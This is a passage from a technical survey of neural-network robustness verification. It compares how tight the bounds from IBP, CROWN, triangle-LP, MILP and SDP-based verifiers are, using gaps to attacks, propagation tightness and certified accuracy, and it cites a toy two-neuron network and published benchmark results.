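| IBP rectangle | 8ε² | [1 − 4ε, 1] | 4ε |
| CROWN, α = 1 | 4ε² | [1 − 3ε, 1 + 2ε] | 5ε |
| CROWN, α = 1/2 | 4ε² | [1 − 3ε, 1 + ε] | 4ε |
| CROWN, α = 0 | 4ε² | [1 − 3ε, 1] | 3ε |
| Triangle | 2ε² | [1 − 3ε, 1] | 3ε |
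| Triangle, plus h1 + h2 ≤ 2ε | 2ε² | [1 − 2ε, 1] | 2ε |

CROWN's area is 4ε² for every slope α, but the width ranges from 3ε to 5ε. Lowering α shrinks the gap between the lower line and the ReLU for negative z and enlarges it by the same area for positive z. CROWN's upper bound on m depends only on the gap at negative z, because the worst case for that bound is at x1 = −ε, where z1 + z2 is negative.

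The smaller area can even give the looser bound. Add ε/2 to the input of both neurons, so that each interval becomes [−1.5ε, 2.5ε]. The area is now 3ε² for α = 1 and 5ε² for α = 0, so the rule picks α = 1. That slope gives an upper bound of 1 + ε on m, while α = 0 gives the exact value, 1. Both slopes give the same lower bound on m.

The original network also shows a small difference between DeepPoly and CROWN, which the literature treats as equivalent. When u = |l|, the areas are equal, and DeepPoly takes α = 0 while CROWN takes α = 1, so their widths here are 3ε and 5ε. Exact ties should be rare in trained networks, but near-ties matter too. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) points out that the slope jumps between 0 and 1 as the interval changes, so a minor change in the input bounds can change the output bounds a lot.

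Area also depends on how the weights are scaled. If we multiply the first layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10, the network computes the same function and CROWN returns the same output bounds, but the area of each first-layer neuron grows a hundredfold. Adding up areas over a network is therefore close to meaningless unless the sum accounts for the later weights.

The area of a single neuron's relaxation also cannot reflect constraints that rule out combinations of values across neurons. In the last row of the table, the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2ε is true of the network and makes the output range exact, yet it leaves each neuron's triangle unchanged. Researchers are still developing relaxations that constrain several neurons together, as in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026).

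### Neuron-wise and network-wise tightness

Choosing the lines is harder for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with no straight pieces, because both the upper and the lower line can vary. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, tested three published ways of choosing them on 20 sigmoid networks, averaging the certified radius over 100 random images per network. VeriNet, which minimises area, had the largest average on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other seven. RobustVerifier, which builds its lines from a Taylor expansion at the middle of the interval, never came first. The 13–7 split shows that neither VeriNet nor DeepCert dominates the other, but it is little help in choosing between them because their averages differed by less than 3% on every network.

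Their small example is stronger evidence. It has two inputs in [−1, 1] and two hidden sigmoids that receive x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, the same sums as in the two-neuron network. With minimum-area lines, the computed range of the margin is [−0.079, 6.073], which includes negative values and so does not prove the property. Tangents at the two ends of the interval are further from the curve over most of the interval, but they give [0.177, 5.817], which proves the property. One likely reason is that the tangents are exact at the ends. The minimum-area upper line reaches 0.935 at z = 2, where the sigmoid is 0.881, so it overstates the neuron's range.

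Zhang, Wu and colleagues conclude that neuron-wise tightness should be distinguished from network-wise tightness. Neuron-wise tightness describes how closely the lines fit one activation function in isolation, by area or a similar criterion. Network-wise tightness depends on the output bounds that all the lines produce together. An approximation is the tightest in this second sense if no other linear approximation gives a higher lower bound or a lower upper bound on any class score. Their theorem that a network-wise tighter approximation lets a verifier prove at least as much follows almost directly from this definition. The definition also leaves many pairs of approximations unranked, such as IBP and CROWN with α = 1 in the two-neuron network.

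Finding the network-wise tightest lines means choosing all of them at once. With one hidden layer this is manageable, because the intervals entering the neurons are fixed. Gradient search on the example above gives [0.307, 5.693], using a mixture of the two kinds of line. With more hidden layers the problem becomes non-convex, because backward substitution multiplies the slopes of successive layers and a product of two free slopes is not convex. A gradient search can therefore stop at a local optimum. The lines in one layer also determine the intervals over which the next layer's lines must be valid.

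Neuron-wise choices are enough in one special case, when all the first-layer weights leaving any one input have the same sign and no later weight is negative. All neurons then reach their maximum at the same corner of the input box, so lines that are exact at the ends of each interval also give the tightest output bounds. On 22 sigmoid networks of this kind, NeWise, the method built on this result, had an average radius 2% to 96% larger than those of its three competitors. (The "251.28%" in the paper's abstract compares standard deviations across images, not averages.) However, the networks of this kind trained on CIFAR-10 were only about 40% accurate. On the 20 networks with mixed signs, NeWise beat its competitors on all 11 convolutional networks but trailed VeriNet and DeepCert by 5% to 12% on the nine fully connected ones.

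Later tools have mostly kept the minimum-area rule as a default or a starting point. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) still describes DeepPoly's slope as minimizing the relaxation area. Luna starts from CROWN's version of the rule, then tunes the slopes against the output bounds, aiming for network-wise tightness. LeCates and Wu list this tuning for ReLU but not yet for the sigmoid, where Luna uses fixed lines.

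### Intermediate bounds

So far the interval [l, u] has been given, but in a deep network the verifier has to compute it for every hidden neuron. A loose interval may straddle zero when the true range does not, so the verifier treats a stable neuron as unstable. If the neuron really is unstable, a wider interval raises the chord and so loosens the relaxation.

One more neuron is enough to show the effect. For a fixed ε, let h3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2ε) and let the margin be 1 − h3. Since h1 + h2 never exceeds 2ε, h3 is always zero and the true margin is always 1. Now compute the last step with CROWN, starting from three different intervals for the input of h3:

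| Source of the interval | Interval | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | [−2ε, 2ε] | 1 − 1.5ε |
| CROWN, α = 0 | [−2ε, ε] | 1 − ε |
| MILP | [−2ε, 0] | 1 |

Replacing CROWN with the triangle LP in the last step changes none of these bounds. An LP that starts from IBP's interval therefore gives a looser bound than CROWN does from its own interval, although the LP is never looser when both start from the same interval. At ε = 0.8, the LP's lower bound is −0.2 and CROWN's is 0.2, so only CROWN proves the property. Someone who compared the two programs without checking the intermediate bounds would wrongly conclude that CROWN has the tighter relaxation.

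A comparison of final-layer methods is fair only if all of them start from the same intermediate bounds. Comparing whole pipelines is also legitimate, as long as the comparison is described that way. Sharing the bounds isolates the effect of the last step, but it prevents α-CROWN from tightening the hidden layers as it runs. A pipeline comparison includes that tightening and any shortcuts, such as CROWN-IBP's use of IBP for the hidden layers. Salman and colleagues note that bounding every hidden neuron can mean solving millions of sub-problems, so such shortcuts are common. They use the label LP-ALL when the LP also bounds the hidden neurons and LP-LAST when it bounds only the output.

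Hidden-layer bounds might themselves serve as a measure of tightness. Zhang, Wu and colleagues compared the hidden intervals of VeriNet and DeepCert on two networks with five hidden layers. VeriNet had the larger certified radius on one network and DeepCert on the other. In both cases, the method with the larger radius mostly had narrower intervals in the later layers. This is expected, since a verifier builds its output bounds from these intervals, but two networks are too few to show how reliable the pattern is.

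Tuning the slopes to tighten the output bounds can loosen some hidden-layer bounds, because one slope may affect several of them. Suppose two neurons in the second layer receive h1 + h2 and h1 − (x1 + x2), and the program uses the same slopes to bound both from below. The lower bound on the first sum is exact when both slopes are 0, while the lower bound on the second is exact when the slope for h1 is 1. If the output depends mainly on the second neuron, gradient steps will raise the slope for h1 and loosen the first neuron's bound.

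LeCates and Wu considered adding a term to Luna's loss that would reward tight hidden bounds directly. They decided against it because the two goals can conflict, and someone would have to tune the balance between them for each network. Hidden widths and counts of unstable neurons are useful for finding where a verifier loses precision, but they shouldn't be used to decide which verifier is tighter.

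### Propagation tightness

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) keeps the verifier fixed and compares networks. Its measure, propagation tightness (τ), is the width of the smallest box containing all the network's outputs, divided by the width of the box IBP returns. It is 1 if IBP is exact and approaches 0 as IBP gets looser. In the two-neuron network, τ = 2ε/4ε = 0.5, the inverse of IBP's normalised width. Like the normalised width, τ doesn't change when the weights are rescaled.

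The smallest box is usually too expensive to compute for a ReLU network, so Mao and colleagues use a local version. In an infinitesimally small box around an input (away from the points where a ReLU switches), each neuron is either on or off and the network is linear. If W1, …, WL are the weight matrices with the rows of inactive neurons set to zero, then for each output

τ = (row sum of |WL···W1|) / (row sum of |WL|···|W1|).

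The numerator multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so paths with opposite signs can cancel, while the denominator takes absolute values first, as IBP does. Where both neurons of the example are on, the two paths from x1 to m each have weight −1, and the two from x2 have weights −1 and +1. The numerator is 2 + 0 and the denominator is 2 + 2, so τ is again 0.5, and all the looseness comes from x2. Where only one neuron is on, nothing cancels and τ = 1. On a small digit classifier trained for a radius of 0.05, the local value was within 0.5% of the true value at radii up to 0.05 and differed from it by 2.2% at 0.1.

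For a linear network with random initial weights, Mao and colleagues prove that τ falls with the square root of the hidden layer's width and exponentially with depth. Training can raise it again, by an amount that depends heavily on the method. They measured this on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network:

| Training method | τ, radius 2/255 | Certified accuracy | τ, radius 8/255 | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
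| PGD (trains on attacked images) | 0.001 | not reported | 0.007 | not reported |
| COLT (no IBP bounds) | 0.009 | 60.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R (IBP bounds with a small weight) | 0.033 | 62.0% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR (IBP on a smaller box) | 0.182 | 57.7% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

SABR and IBP give the cleanest comparison, because the certified accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers. At the smaller radius, IBP's intervals are about 5.5 times too wide on the SABR network and only 1.2 times too wide on the IBP network. Yet MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, proved more images robust on the SABR network, which also classified more unperturbed images correctly (75.6% against 63.0%). Making IBP nearly exact requires the signs of different paths to agree, which restricts what a network can learn. A low τ therefore indicates that IBP will do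 badly on a network, but a stronger verifier may still prove many images robust.

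## The gap to an exact answer or to an attack

An output interval's width shows how uncertain a verifier leaves the output, but not how far its lower bound lies from the true worst-case margin. The gap m* − L measures that distance directly. It is zero if the bound is exact and positive if the bound is loose. Computing it requires m*, which is out of reach for most large networks, so many studies replace m* with an attack bound and report A − L. This measured gap is the sum of two quantities, neither of which can be negative if the verifier is sound:

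A − L = (m* − L) + (A − m*)

Here m* − L is the looseness of the verifier and A − m* is the weakness of the attack. The measured gap never understates the verifier's looseness, so a small value shows that the verifier is tight and the attack is strong. We can't tell from a large value alone whether the verifier is loose, the attack is weak, or both.

### Weak attacks

In the two-neuron network, m* = 1 − 2ε, IBP's lower bound is 1 − 4ε and CROWN's is 1 − 3ε. The true gaps are 2ε and ε, so moving from IBP to CROWN closes half the gap. Suppose the attack stops halfway to the edge of the box, at x1 = ε/2 and x2 = 0, where the margin is 1 − ε. The measured gaps become 3ε and 2ε, and the same improvement appears to close only a third of the gap.

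| Margin the attack finds | Gap for IBP | Gap for CROWN | Share closed by CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 2ε (exact) | 2ε | ε | 1/2 |
| 1 − ε | 3ε | 2ε | 1/3 |
| 1 (start in the flat wedge) | 4ε | 3ε | 1/4 |

CROWN's gap is smaller than IBP's by ε in every row, because A cancels when we subtract the gaps. For the same reason, a shared attack cannot change the order of two verifiers on an instance. However, a weak attack makes the share of the gap closed, (L2 − L1)/(A − L1), too small, because it inflates the denominator.

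Comparisons between networks or between papers are less reliable, because the attack can be weaker on one side than on the other. If a paper used a stronger attack that lowered A from 1 − ε to 1 − 2ε, CROWN's measured gap would halve with no change to the verifier. It is better to report L and A separately, along with the attack's steps and restarts. The best choice for A is the lowest margin that any method has found on the instance.

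PGD is weakest on borderline instances. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact distance from test images to their nearest adversarial examples, then ran PGD from one random start per image. PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the perturbation radius. PGD only succeeds if it starts at a point from which the slope leads to a counterexample, and there are probably fewer such points when the counterexamples lie near the edge of the region. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network whose adversarial examples mostly lie close to the permitted radius, so that it looks robust under PGD when it isn't.

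### Relative gaps

Dividing by the size of the reference gives a relative gap, (m* − L)/|m*| or (A − L)/|A|. This cancels any factor multiplying the last layer, but it behaves badly when the reference is close to zero. CROWN's results on the two-neuron network show the problem:

| ε | m* | CROWN's gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 200% |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2,450% |
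| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | undefined |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 300% |

The verifier's looseness grows steadily with ε. The relative gap becomes very large around ε = 0.5 only because the true margin crosses zero there. Difficult benchmark instances often lie near this crossing, so a few of them can dominate the mean relative gap.

A weaker attack can make the relative gap look better. At ε = 0.49, an attack that finds only 1 − ε = 0.51 doubles CROWN's gap from 0.49 to 0.98, but the relative gap falls from 2,450% to 192% because the denominator grows by a larger factor.

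When the reference is positive, a relative gap below 100% means that L is positive and the proof succeeds. Dividing the gap by m0, the margin of the unperturbed input, keeps it from exploding unless m0 is itself close to zero. In the example m0 = 1, so CROWN's normalised gap at ε = 0.49 is 0.49. Another option is to divide one verifier's true gap by another's. In the example, CROWN's true gap is half of IBP's at every ε, including 0.5. This ratio is unusable only if the verifier in the denominator is exact or nearly exact.

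### Counting the gap in instances

We can also measure the gap over a whole test set by counting instances. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, compare two shares of the test inputs. The verification bound is the share for which the verifier proves the property, and the adversarial bound is the share for which an attack finds no counterexample. The true share lies between them:

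verification bound ≤ true share ≤ adversarial bound

The difference between the two bounds is the share of inputs left undecided. The verifier can miss at most this share, so Qin and colleagues use it to measure tightness. They verified nonlinear properties of networks, for which exact answers are hard to compute.

One property required a CIFAR-10 classifier's mistakes to stay semantically close to the true label, for example confusing one vehicle with another. The difference was below 0.9 percentage points at every radius up to 6/255. Another property limited the expected error when a system adds two handwritten digits. For this property, the difference was below 1.5 points up to radius 2/255 but reached about 13 points at 6/255. Qin and colleagues suspect that the relaxation handles products of probabilities poorly.

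The last test used a network that predicts the motion of a damped pendulum, whose energy should never increase. The pendulum's state has only three variables, so Qin and colleagues could compare the verifier with a search over a grid of 239,000 points. At radius 0.02, the search found no violation for 73.98% of test points, and the verifier proved the property for 70.00%. The difference grew to 22.05 percentage points at radius 0.06. A violation could still lie between grid points, so the search is a very thorough attack, although they call it exhaustive, and 73.98% is an upper bound on the true share.

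Counting instances avoids division by a margin near zero, but it discards the size of the gap. An instance with L = −0.01 counts the same as one with L = −10, so a verifier's bounds can become much tighter without changing the count.

### Exact answers from MILP

MILP finds m* if it finishes, but in the worst case the number of on/off combinations it must check doubles with each unstable neuron. Stable neurons need no binary variable, so the running time depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network.

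Tjeng and colleagues verified two digit classifiers with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. At radius 0.1, one had an average of 121 unstable neurons and took 3.5 seconds per image to verify, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. A network with 107,496 units that was trained to be verifiable took only 15 seconds, but one with 500 hidden neurons took 312 seconds.

Exact gaps therefore come mostly from networks that are small or easy to verify, apart from artificial instances built to have known answers. Results on one kind of network may not carry over to another. On small digit classifiers with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best incomplete verifier certified less than half the true radius on average, and the gap was larger for the deeper network. Networks trained to minimize a verifier's bound usually have much smaller gaps under that verifier.

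Where MILP does finish, its exact answer lets us work out how much of the measured gap comes from the verifier and how much from the attack. The table below does this for the robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as they are or after some allowed perturbation. PGD gives a lower bound on this error, and a verifier gives an upper bound. The figures are for digit classifiers on which Tjeng and colleagues settled every test image, and the upper bounds come from earlier incomplete verifiers.

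| Training | Radius | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Earlier upper bound | Share of gap due to PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP-based bound | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 16% |
| LP-based bound | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 14% |
| LP-based bound | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 25% |
| LP-based bound | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 42% |
| PGD-attacked images | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% | 11% |

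At radius 0.4, the gap between PGD and the verifier is 23.3 points, but only 13.5 of them come from the verifier's looseness. The rest come from the attack, and that amount varies too much between rows for a fixed correction to work.

A MILP solver uses branch and bound and keeps two bounds on m* as it runs. The lower bound comes from relaxing the parts of the problem it has not yet settled, and the upper bound is the smallest margin it has found at an actual input. If the solver stops early, m* lies between the two, so the run gives a verifier's bound and an attack's bound instead of an exact answer.

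If the solver has split the two-neuron network at ε = 0.4 only on the sign of z1, and bounds each part with the triangle LP alone, its lower bound is still −0.2, even if it has already found an input with the true minimum margin of 0.2. The property is true, but the solver cannot yet prove it because the interval [−0.2, 0.2] includes negative margins.

The same applies to a test set, where unfinished runs are effectively missing data. Tjeng and colleagues tried three solvers on the classifier in the table's first row. The commercial solver Gurobi found the exact error, 4.38%. The open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK only bounded it, Cbc between 4.30% and 4.82% and GLPK between 3.50% and 7.30%. PGD alone found more errors than GLPK, so the lower bound from an unfinished MILP run can be a worse reference than an ordinary attack.

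### Signed differences

When the exact worst-case margin m* is known, it is useful to keep the sign of m* − B for any estimate B. The difference is at least zero for a sound verifier and at most zero for an attack. Some training methods use estimates that can be above or below m*. SABR, for example, runs an attack and then applies IBP to a small box near the point the attack found.

On the two-neuron network, suppose the attack reaches x1 = ε, x2 = 0 and the small box is a tenth as wide as the full one. SABR centres the small box at x1 = 0.9ε so that it fits inside the full one. Each hidden neuron is then at most 1.1ε, and the estimate is 1 − 2.2ε, only 0.2ε below m*. But if the attack starts in the flat wedge at x1 = −ε, x2 = 0, it never moves. Both neurons output zero throughout the small box, so the estimate is 1, which is 2ε too high.

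Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) plotted these signed differences for 100 images of digits in *Certified Training*, using MILP to compute the exact values. They used two networks, one trained with IBP and the other with SABR, each with only three layers to keep MILP tractable. IBP's bounds were relatively loose, especially on the SABR-trained network. SABR's estimates were closer to m* on average than either IBP's bounds or the margins found by a 50-step PGD attack, but they often overstated robustness and so can't certify it. They can still be useful in a training loss, where closeness matters more than soundness. A histogram of absolute differences would not show which estimates overstate robustness, and an average of signed differences could be close to zero because errors in opposite directions cancel.

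### The triangle LP optimum as a reference

The triangle LP is another useful reference. If P is its optimum, the verifier's looseness splits again:

m* − L = (m* − P) + (P − L)

The relaxation causes the gap m* − P, which remains even if a program solves the relaxed problem exactly. The gap P − L comes from solving that problem only approximately or from using a looser relaxation. On the two-neuron network, P = 1 − 3ε, so half of IBP's total gap of 2ε comes from the triangle relaxation and half from IBP's looser relaxation. CROWN's lower bound already equals P, so improving it requires a tighter relaxation or branching rather than more gradient steps.

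The split requires computing P and L with the same intermediate bounds, because P − L can otherwise be negative. It also requires solving the LP to its optimum. Salman and colleagues note that an algorithm working on the dual problem, an equivalent maximization, can stop at any time and still return a valid lower bound. Minimizing the LP directly doesn't provide this guarantee, because stopping early can leave a value above P.

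### The 2019 barrier experiment

Salman and colleagues used PGD, MILP and the triangle LP together to measure how much a better LP solver could tighten the bounds. LP-ALL, which also bounds the hidden neurons by LP, represents the barrier, meaning the tightest bounds this relaxation can give. LP-GREEDY is a fast method that sets the dual variables by a fixed rule instead of optimizing them. If LP-ALL had closed most of the gap between LP-GREEDY and the attack, the obvious next step would have been to build faster solvers for the same relaxation.

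The experiment solved roughly 100 million small problems on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 CPU-years. One part bounded the robust error of digit classifiers, with a time limit of one hour per image for MILP. These results are for MLP-B, a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The prefix ADV means training on PGD-attacked images, NOR means ordinary training, and LPD means training on an LP-based bound.

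| Network | Radius | PGD lower bound | MILP range | LP-ALL upper bound | LP-GREEDY upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

MILP reached its time limit on some images for the ADV and NOR networks, so the exact errors of these networks are unknown. For ADV-MLP-B, LP-ALL overstates the error by 27 points if the true error is 34.37% and by 45 points if it is 16.25%. Replacing LP-GREEDY with LP-ALL closes only 18% to 26% of the gap to the exact answer, so most of the looseness comes from the relaxation in either case.

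PGD and MILP's lower bound are close on this network, but that is weak evidence that the attack was strong, because MILP left 18 points unresolved and some of those images may have counterexamples that neither method found.

The results differ on the LPD networks, where MILP finished. At radius 0.3, LP-GREEDY overstates the exact error by 7.00 points and LP-ALL by only 0.32, so LP-ALL closes 95% of LP-GREEDY's gap. With PGD as the reference, it would appear to close only 70%, because the attack missed 2.56 points of real error. The relaxation is nearly exact here, and LP-GREEDY's fixed rule causes most of its overstatement. This network is of little practical use because it misclassifies 39% of images even without a perturbation.

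The other part of the experiment compared radii. For each of ten images, a search found the largest radius at which each LP method could prove robustness and the smallest at which PGD found a counterexample. Salman and colleagues report the percentage gap

100 × (PGD radius − LP radius) / PGD radius.

This percentage gap stays between 0 and 100% because the LP radius never exceeds the PGD radius, whereas a relative gap in the margin can grow without bound as the margin approaches zero. On handwritten digits, the PGD radius was 1.5 to 5 times the LP radius for ordinarily trained and ADV networks, and usually less than 1.5 times for LPD networks. On CIFAR-10, it was about 1.5 to 2 times the LP radius. For one ordinarily trained convolutional network, the median percentage gap was 69% with LP-GREEDY and still 61% with LP-ALL.

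The comparison uses only ten images, and some of the smaller differences are too small for the search to resolve, because the LP searches stopped at a tolerance of 5% of LP-GREEDY's radius to save time. On the LPD version of the same convolutional network, LP-ALL's mean radius is 0.1608, which is 5% above LP-GREEDY's 0.1532 and looks like a single step of the search. PGD's weakness also contributes to these gaps, but measuring how much would require exact radii. The broad result is still convincing, because the robust errors show the same pattern and do not depend on PGD alone.

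### How far newer verifiers have narrowed the gap

The barrier still applies to tools released in 2026, such as Luna. Luna's α-CROWN can approach LP-ALL's bound with much less computation but cannot exceed it. Other methods have passed the barrier by using branch and bound or by relaxing several neurons together.

For box-shaped input regions, branch and bound leaves only a small gap between the share of images that resist attack and the share it proves robust, provided the network was trained to be verifiable. Müller and colleagues evaluated several CIFAR-10 networks with MN-BaB, which combines branch and bound with multi-neuron constraints. At radius 8/255, an IBP-trained network resisted attack on 35.43% of images, and MN-BaB proved 35.30% robust. For a SABR-trained network, the figures were 35.70% and 35.25%. At radius 2/255, the gap was 3.2 percentage points for SABR and 5.2 for COLT,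 which trains without IBP bounds. These gaps are small partly because of the training, so MN-BaB may leave larger gaps on ordinary networks.

Progress has been greater but less even for ℓ2 perturbations, which limit the Euclidean length of the whole change to the input, so the region is a ball instead of a box. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute the looseness of ordinary bound propagation for these perturbations to the way it relaxes neurons, which encloses a ball of possible values in a box. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface is.

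The two-neuron network shows the effect if its inputs lie in a disc of radius ε. The true minimum is still 1 − 2ε, at x1 = ε and x2 = 0. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, we have

m = 1 − x1 − (|z1| + |z2|)/2.

Each z can reach √2·ε. CROWN allows both to reach it at once, which gives m ≥ 1 − x1 − √2·ε and a lower bound of about 1 − 2.41ε. But on the disc, z1² + z2² is at most 2ε², so |z1| + |z2| never exceeds 2ε. SDP-CROWN uses this joint limit to replace √2·ε with ε, which makes the bound exactly 1 − 2ε. The idea comes from semidefinite programming (SDP), a kind of convex optimization that can constrain products of neuron values. A full SDP is too slow for large networks, but SDP-CROWN adds only one parameter per layer to α-CROWN.

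Chiu and colleagues measured the share of 200 images that each verifier proved robust and compared it with an upper limit from PGD. Their branch-and-bound verifiers were β-CROWN, which adds splitting to α-CROWN, and two extensions with further constraints, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. The table gives the best of the three results for four of the nine networks.

| Network | PGD upper limit | SDP-CROWN | Best branch and bound | α-CROWN | LP-ALL |
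|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 54% | 32.5% | 41% | 1.5% | 9% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 84.5% | 81.5% | 19.5% | 0% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 47% | 42.5% | 36% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 72.5% | 63.5% | 6% | 2.5% | too slow |

ConvLarge has about 65,000 neurons, far more than the networks in Salman and colleagues' robust-error experiment. On ConvLarge, SDP-CROWN leaves at most 9 points undecided, while the best branch-and-bound verifier leaves 66.5. SDP-CROWN takes 73 seconds per image, compared with more than 280. On eight of the nine networks, its gap to PGD is between 3 and 10 points.

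We can't measure progress by subtracting these gaps from the 2019 ones, because the shape of the region, the networks and their training all differ. Chiu and colleagues retrained every network so that its output could change only slowly with its input. On ConvLarge, a very simple bound that multiplies one number per layer proved 47.5% of images robust, so the training explains part of SDP-CROWN's success. The results also show that branching is not always enough, because when the starting relaxation is very loose and many neurons are unstable, the verifier may run out of time before its splits make much difference.

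The exception is the small fully connected network, where SDP-CROWN's gap to PGD is 21.5 points. A full SDP relaxation, which took about 0.3 hours per image, proved 53% of images robust on this network. PGD gives an upper bound of 54%, so the true share is between 53% and 54%, and at least 20.5 points of the gap come from SDP-CROWN rather than the attack. A slower, tighter verifier can therefore help show how much of a gap comes from the verifier and how much from the attack, even without an exact answer.

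## Certified accuracy and certified radius

Most studies compare verifiers by counting proofs rather than measuring gaps. The count depends on the perturbation radius ε, because a larger box contains more inputs and usually makes the proof harder. A verifier's certification curve shows the share of test inputs it proves robust at each ε. Certified accuracy is that share at one radius, and an input's certified radius is the largest ε at which the verifier can prove it robust.

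### The certification curve

An example with three inputs shows how much the choice of radius matters. Suppose the two-neuron network has the margin c − h1 − h2, where c is 0.5 for the first input, 1 for the second and 2 for the third. The lower bound is c − 4ε for IBP and c − 3ε for CROWN, and the true minimum is c − 2ε. A verifier certifies an input when its bound is positive.

| ε | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN | Certified by an exact verifier |
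|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

CROWN's bound is higher than IBP's by ε on every input at every radius, but the two methods certify different numbers of inputs only at radii 0.3 and 0.6. A test only at 0.3 would make CROWN look as good as the exact verifier, and a test only at 0.4 would make it look no better than IBP.

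The certified radii don't depend on such a choice. They are c/4 for IBP, c/3 for CROWN and c/2 for the exact verifier, so on every input CROWN's radius is a third larger than IBP's and a third smaller than the exact verifier's.

The area under a certification curve equals the mean certified radius, because each of n inputs contributes a strip of height 1/n that is as long as its radius. (A misclassified input has radius zero and contributes nothing.) In the example the area is 0.29 for IBP, 0.39 for CROWN and 0.58 for the exact verifier. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, use this area to measure tightness. They trained eight networks and tried to certify the test images at 100 radii with each of five relaxations. These are the areas for two digit classifiers with the same architecture:

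| Relaxation | Ordinary training, radii up to 0.07 | Trained on PGD-attacked images, radii up to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 4.76 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 4.20 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 9.21 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 9.77 |

DeepZ gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin. hBox treats unstable neurons as IBP does but keeps the exact linear formula for stable ones. The shares are percentages, so an area of 3.36 corresponds to a mean radius of 0.0336. This mean counts any radius beyond the tested range as the largest radius tested.

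CROWN had the largest area on all eight networks, DeepZ the next largest and IBP the smallest. hBox had a larger area than CROWN-IBP on three networks and a smaller one on the other five. hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP, but most of the ranking is empirical and could change on other networks.

Qin and colleagues plot their verification and adversarial bounds as two such curves, with the true curve between them.

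### What certified accuracy mixes in and leaves out

Certified accuracy is the product of three fractions: the fraction of inputs that the network classifies correctly, the fraction of those that are truly robust, and the fraction of the truly robust inputs that the verifier can prove robust, which is the only one that depends on how tight the bounds are.

Certified accuracy can therefore be low even when the verifier is excellent. *SoK* (2020), a survey that also benchmarks verifiers, reports results for 100 CIFAR-10 images at radius 8/255. One small network trained with CROWN-IBP classified 31% of the images correctly, and 28% under a PGD attack. Twelve of the 17 verifiers reached a certified accuracy of 27% on this network, so each of them missed at most one robust image. Dividing by the number of correctly classified images instead of all images would turn 27% into 87% with the same proofs,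 so comparing results requires knowing which denominator was used.

If two verifiers run on the same network and images, any difference in certified accuracy comes from the verifiers. Differences between networks are harder to interpret. Qin and colleagues used one verifier on two models of a pendulum with similar predictive accuracy. The verifier proved that energy never increases for 64.16% of test points on one model and 34.53% on the other. The first model may meet this condition more often, or it may be easier to verify. Its predictions stayed much closer to a simulation over 200 steps, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

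Like any count of instances, certified accuracy also does not measure how far each bound is from zero. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) used an SDP relaxation to bound the nine margins of an image of an eight, first with some constraints removed and then with all constraints included. The full relaxation raised all nine lower bounds, by between 0.17 and 0.40, but only the bound on the margin over the class "two" changed sign. It rose from −0.04 to 0.18, which turned a failed proof into a successful one. If that bound had started just above zero, the same improvements would have left certified accuracy unchanged.

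Maleki and Adibi note that papers seldom compare the bounds themselves and more commonly report the share of inputs certified, which they consider intuitive and directly comparable across methods. This measure has other advantages that help explain its popularity. It needs no exact answer for reference, and rescaling the network's outputs doesn't affect it. It also works for verifiers that return only a verdict, including branch-and-bound programs that stop as soon as they have a proof. Trivial improvements to the bounds don't raise it. In one of Maleki and Adibi's tests, restoring the last constraints to the SDP relaxation changed an image's bounds by at most 0.0002, and certified accuracy stayed at 88%.

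### Choosing the radius

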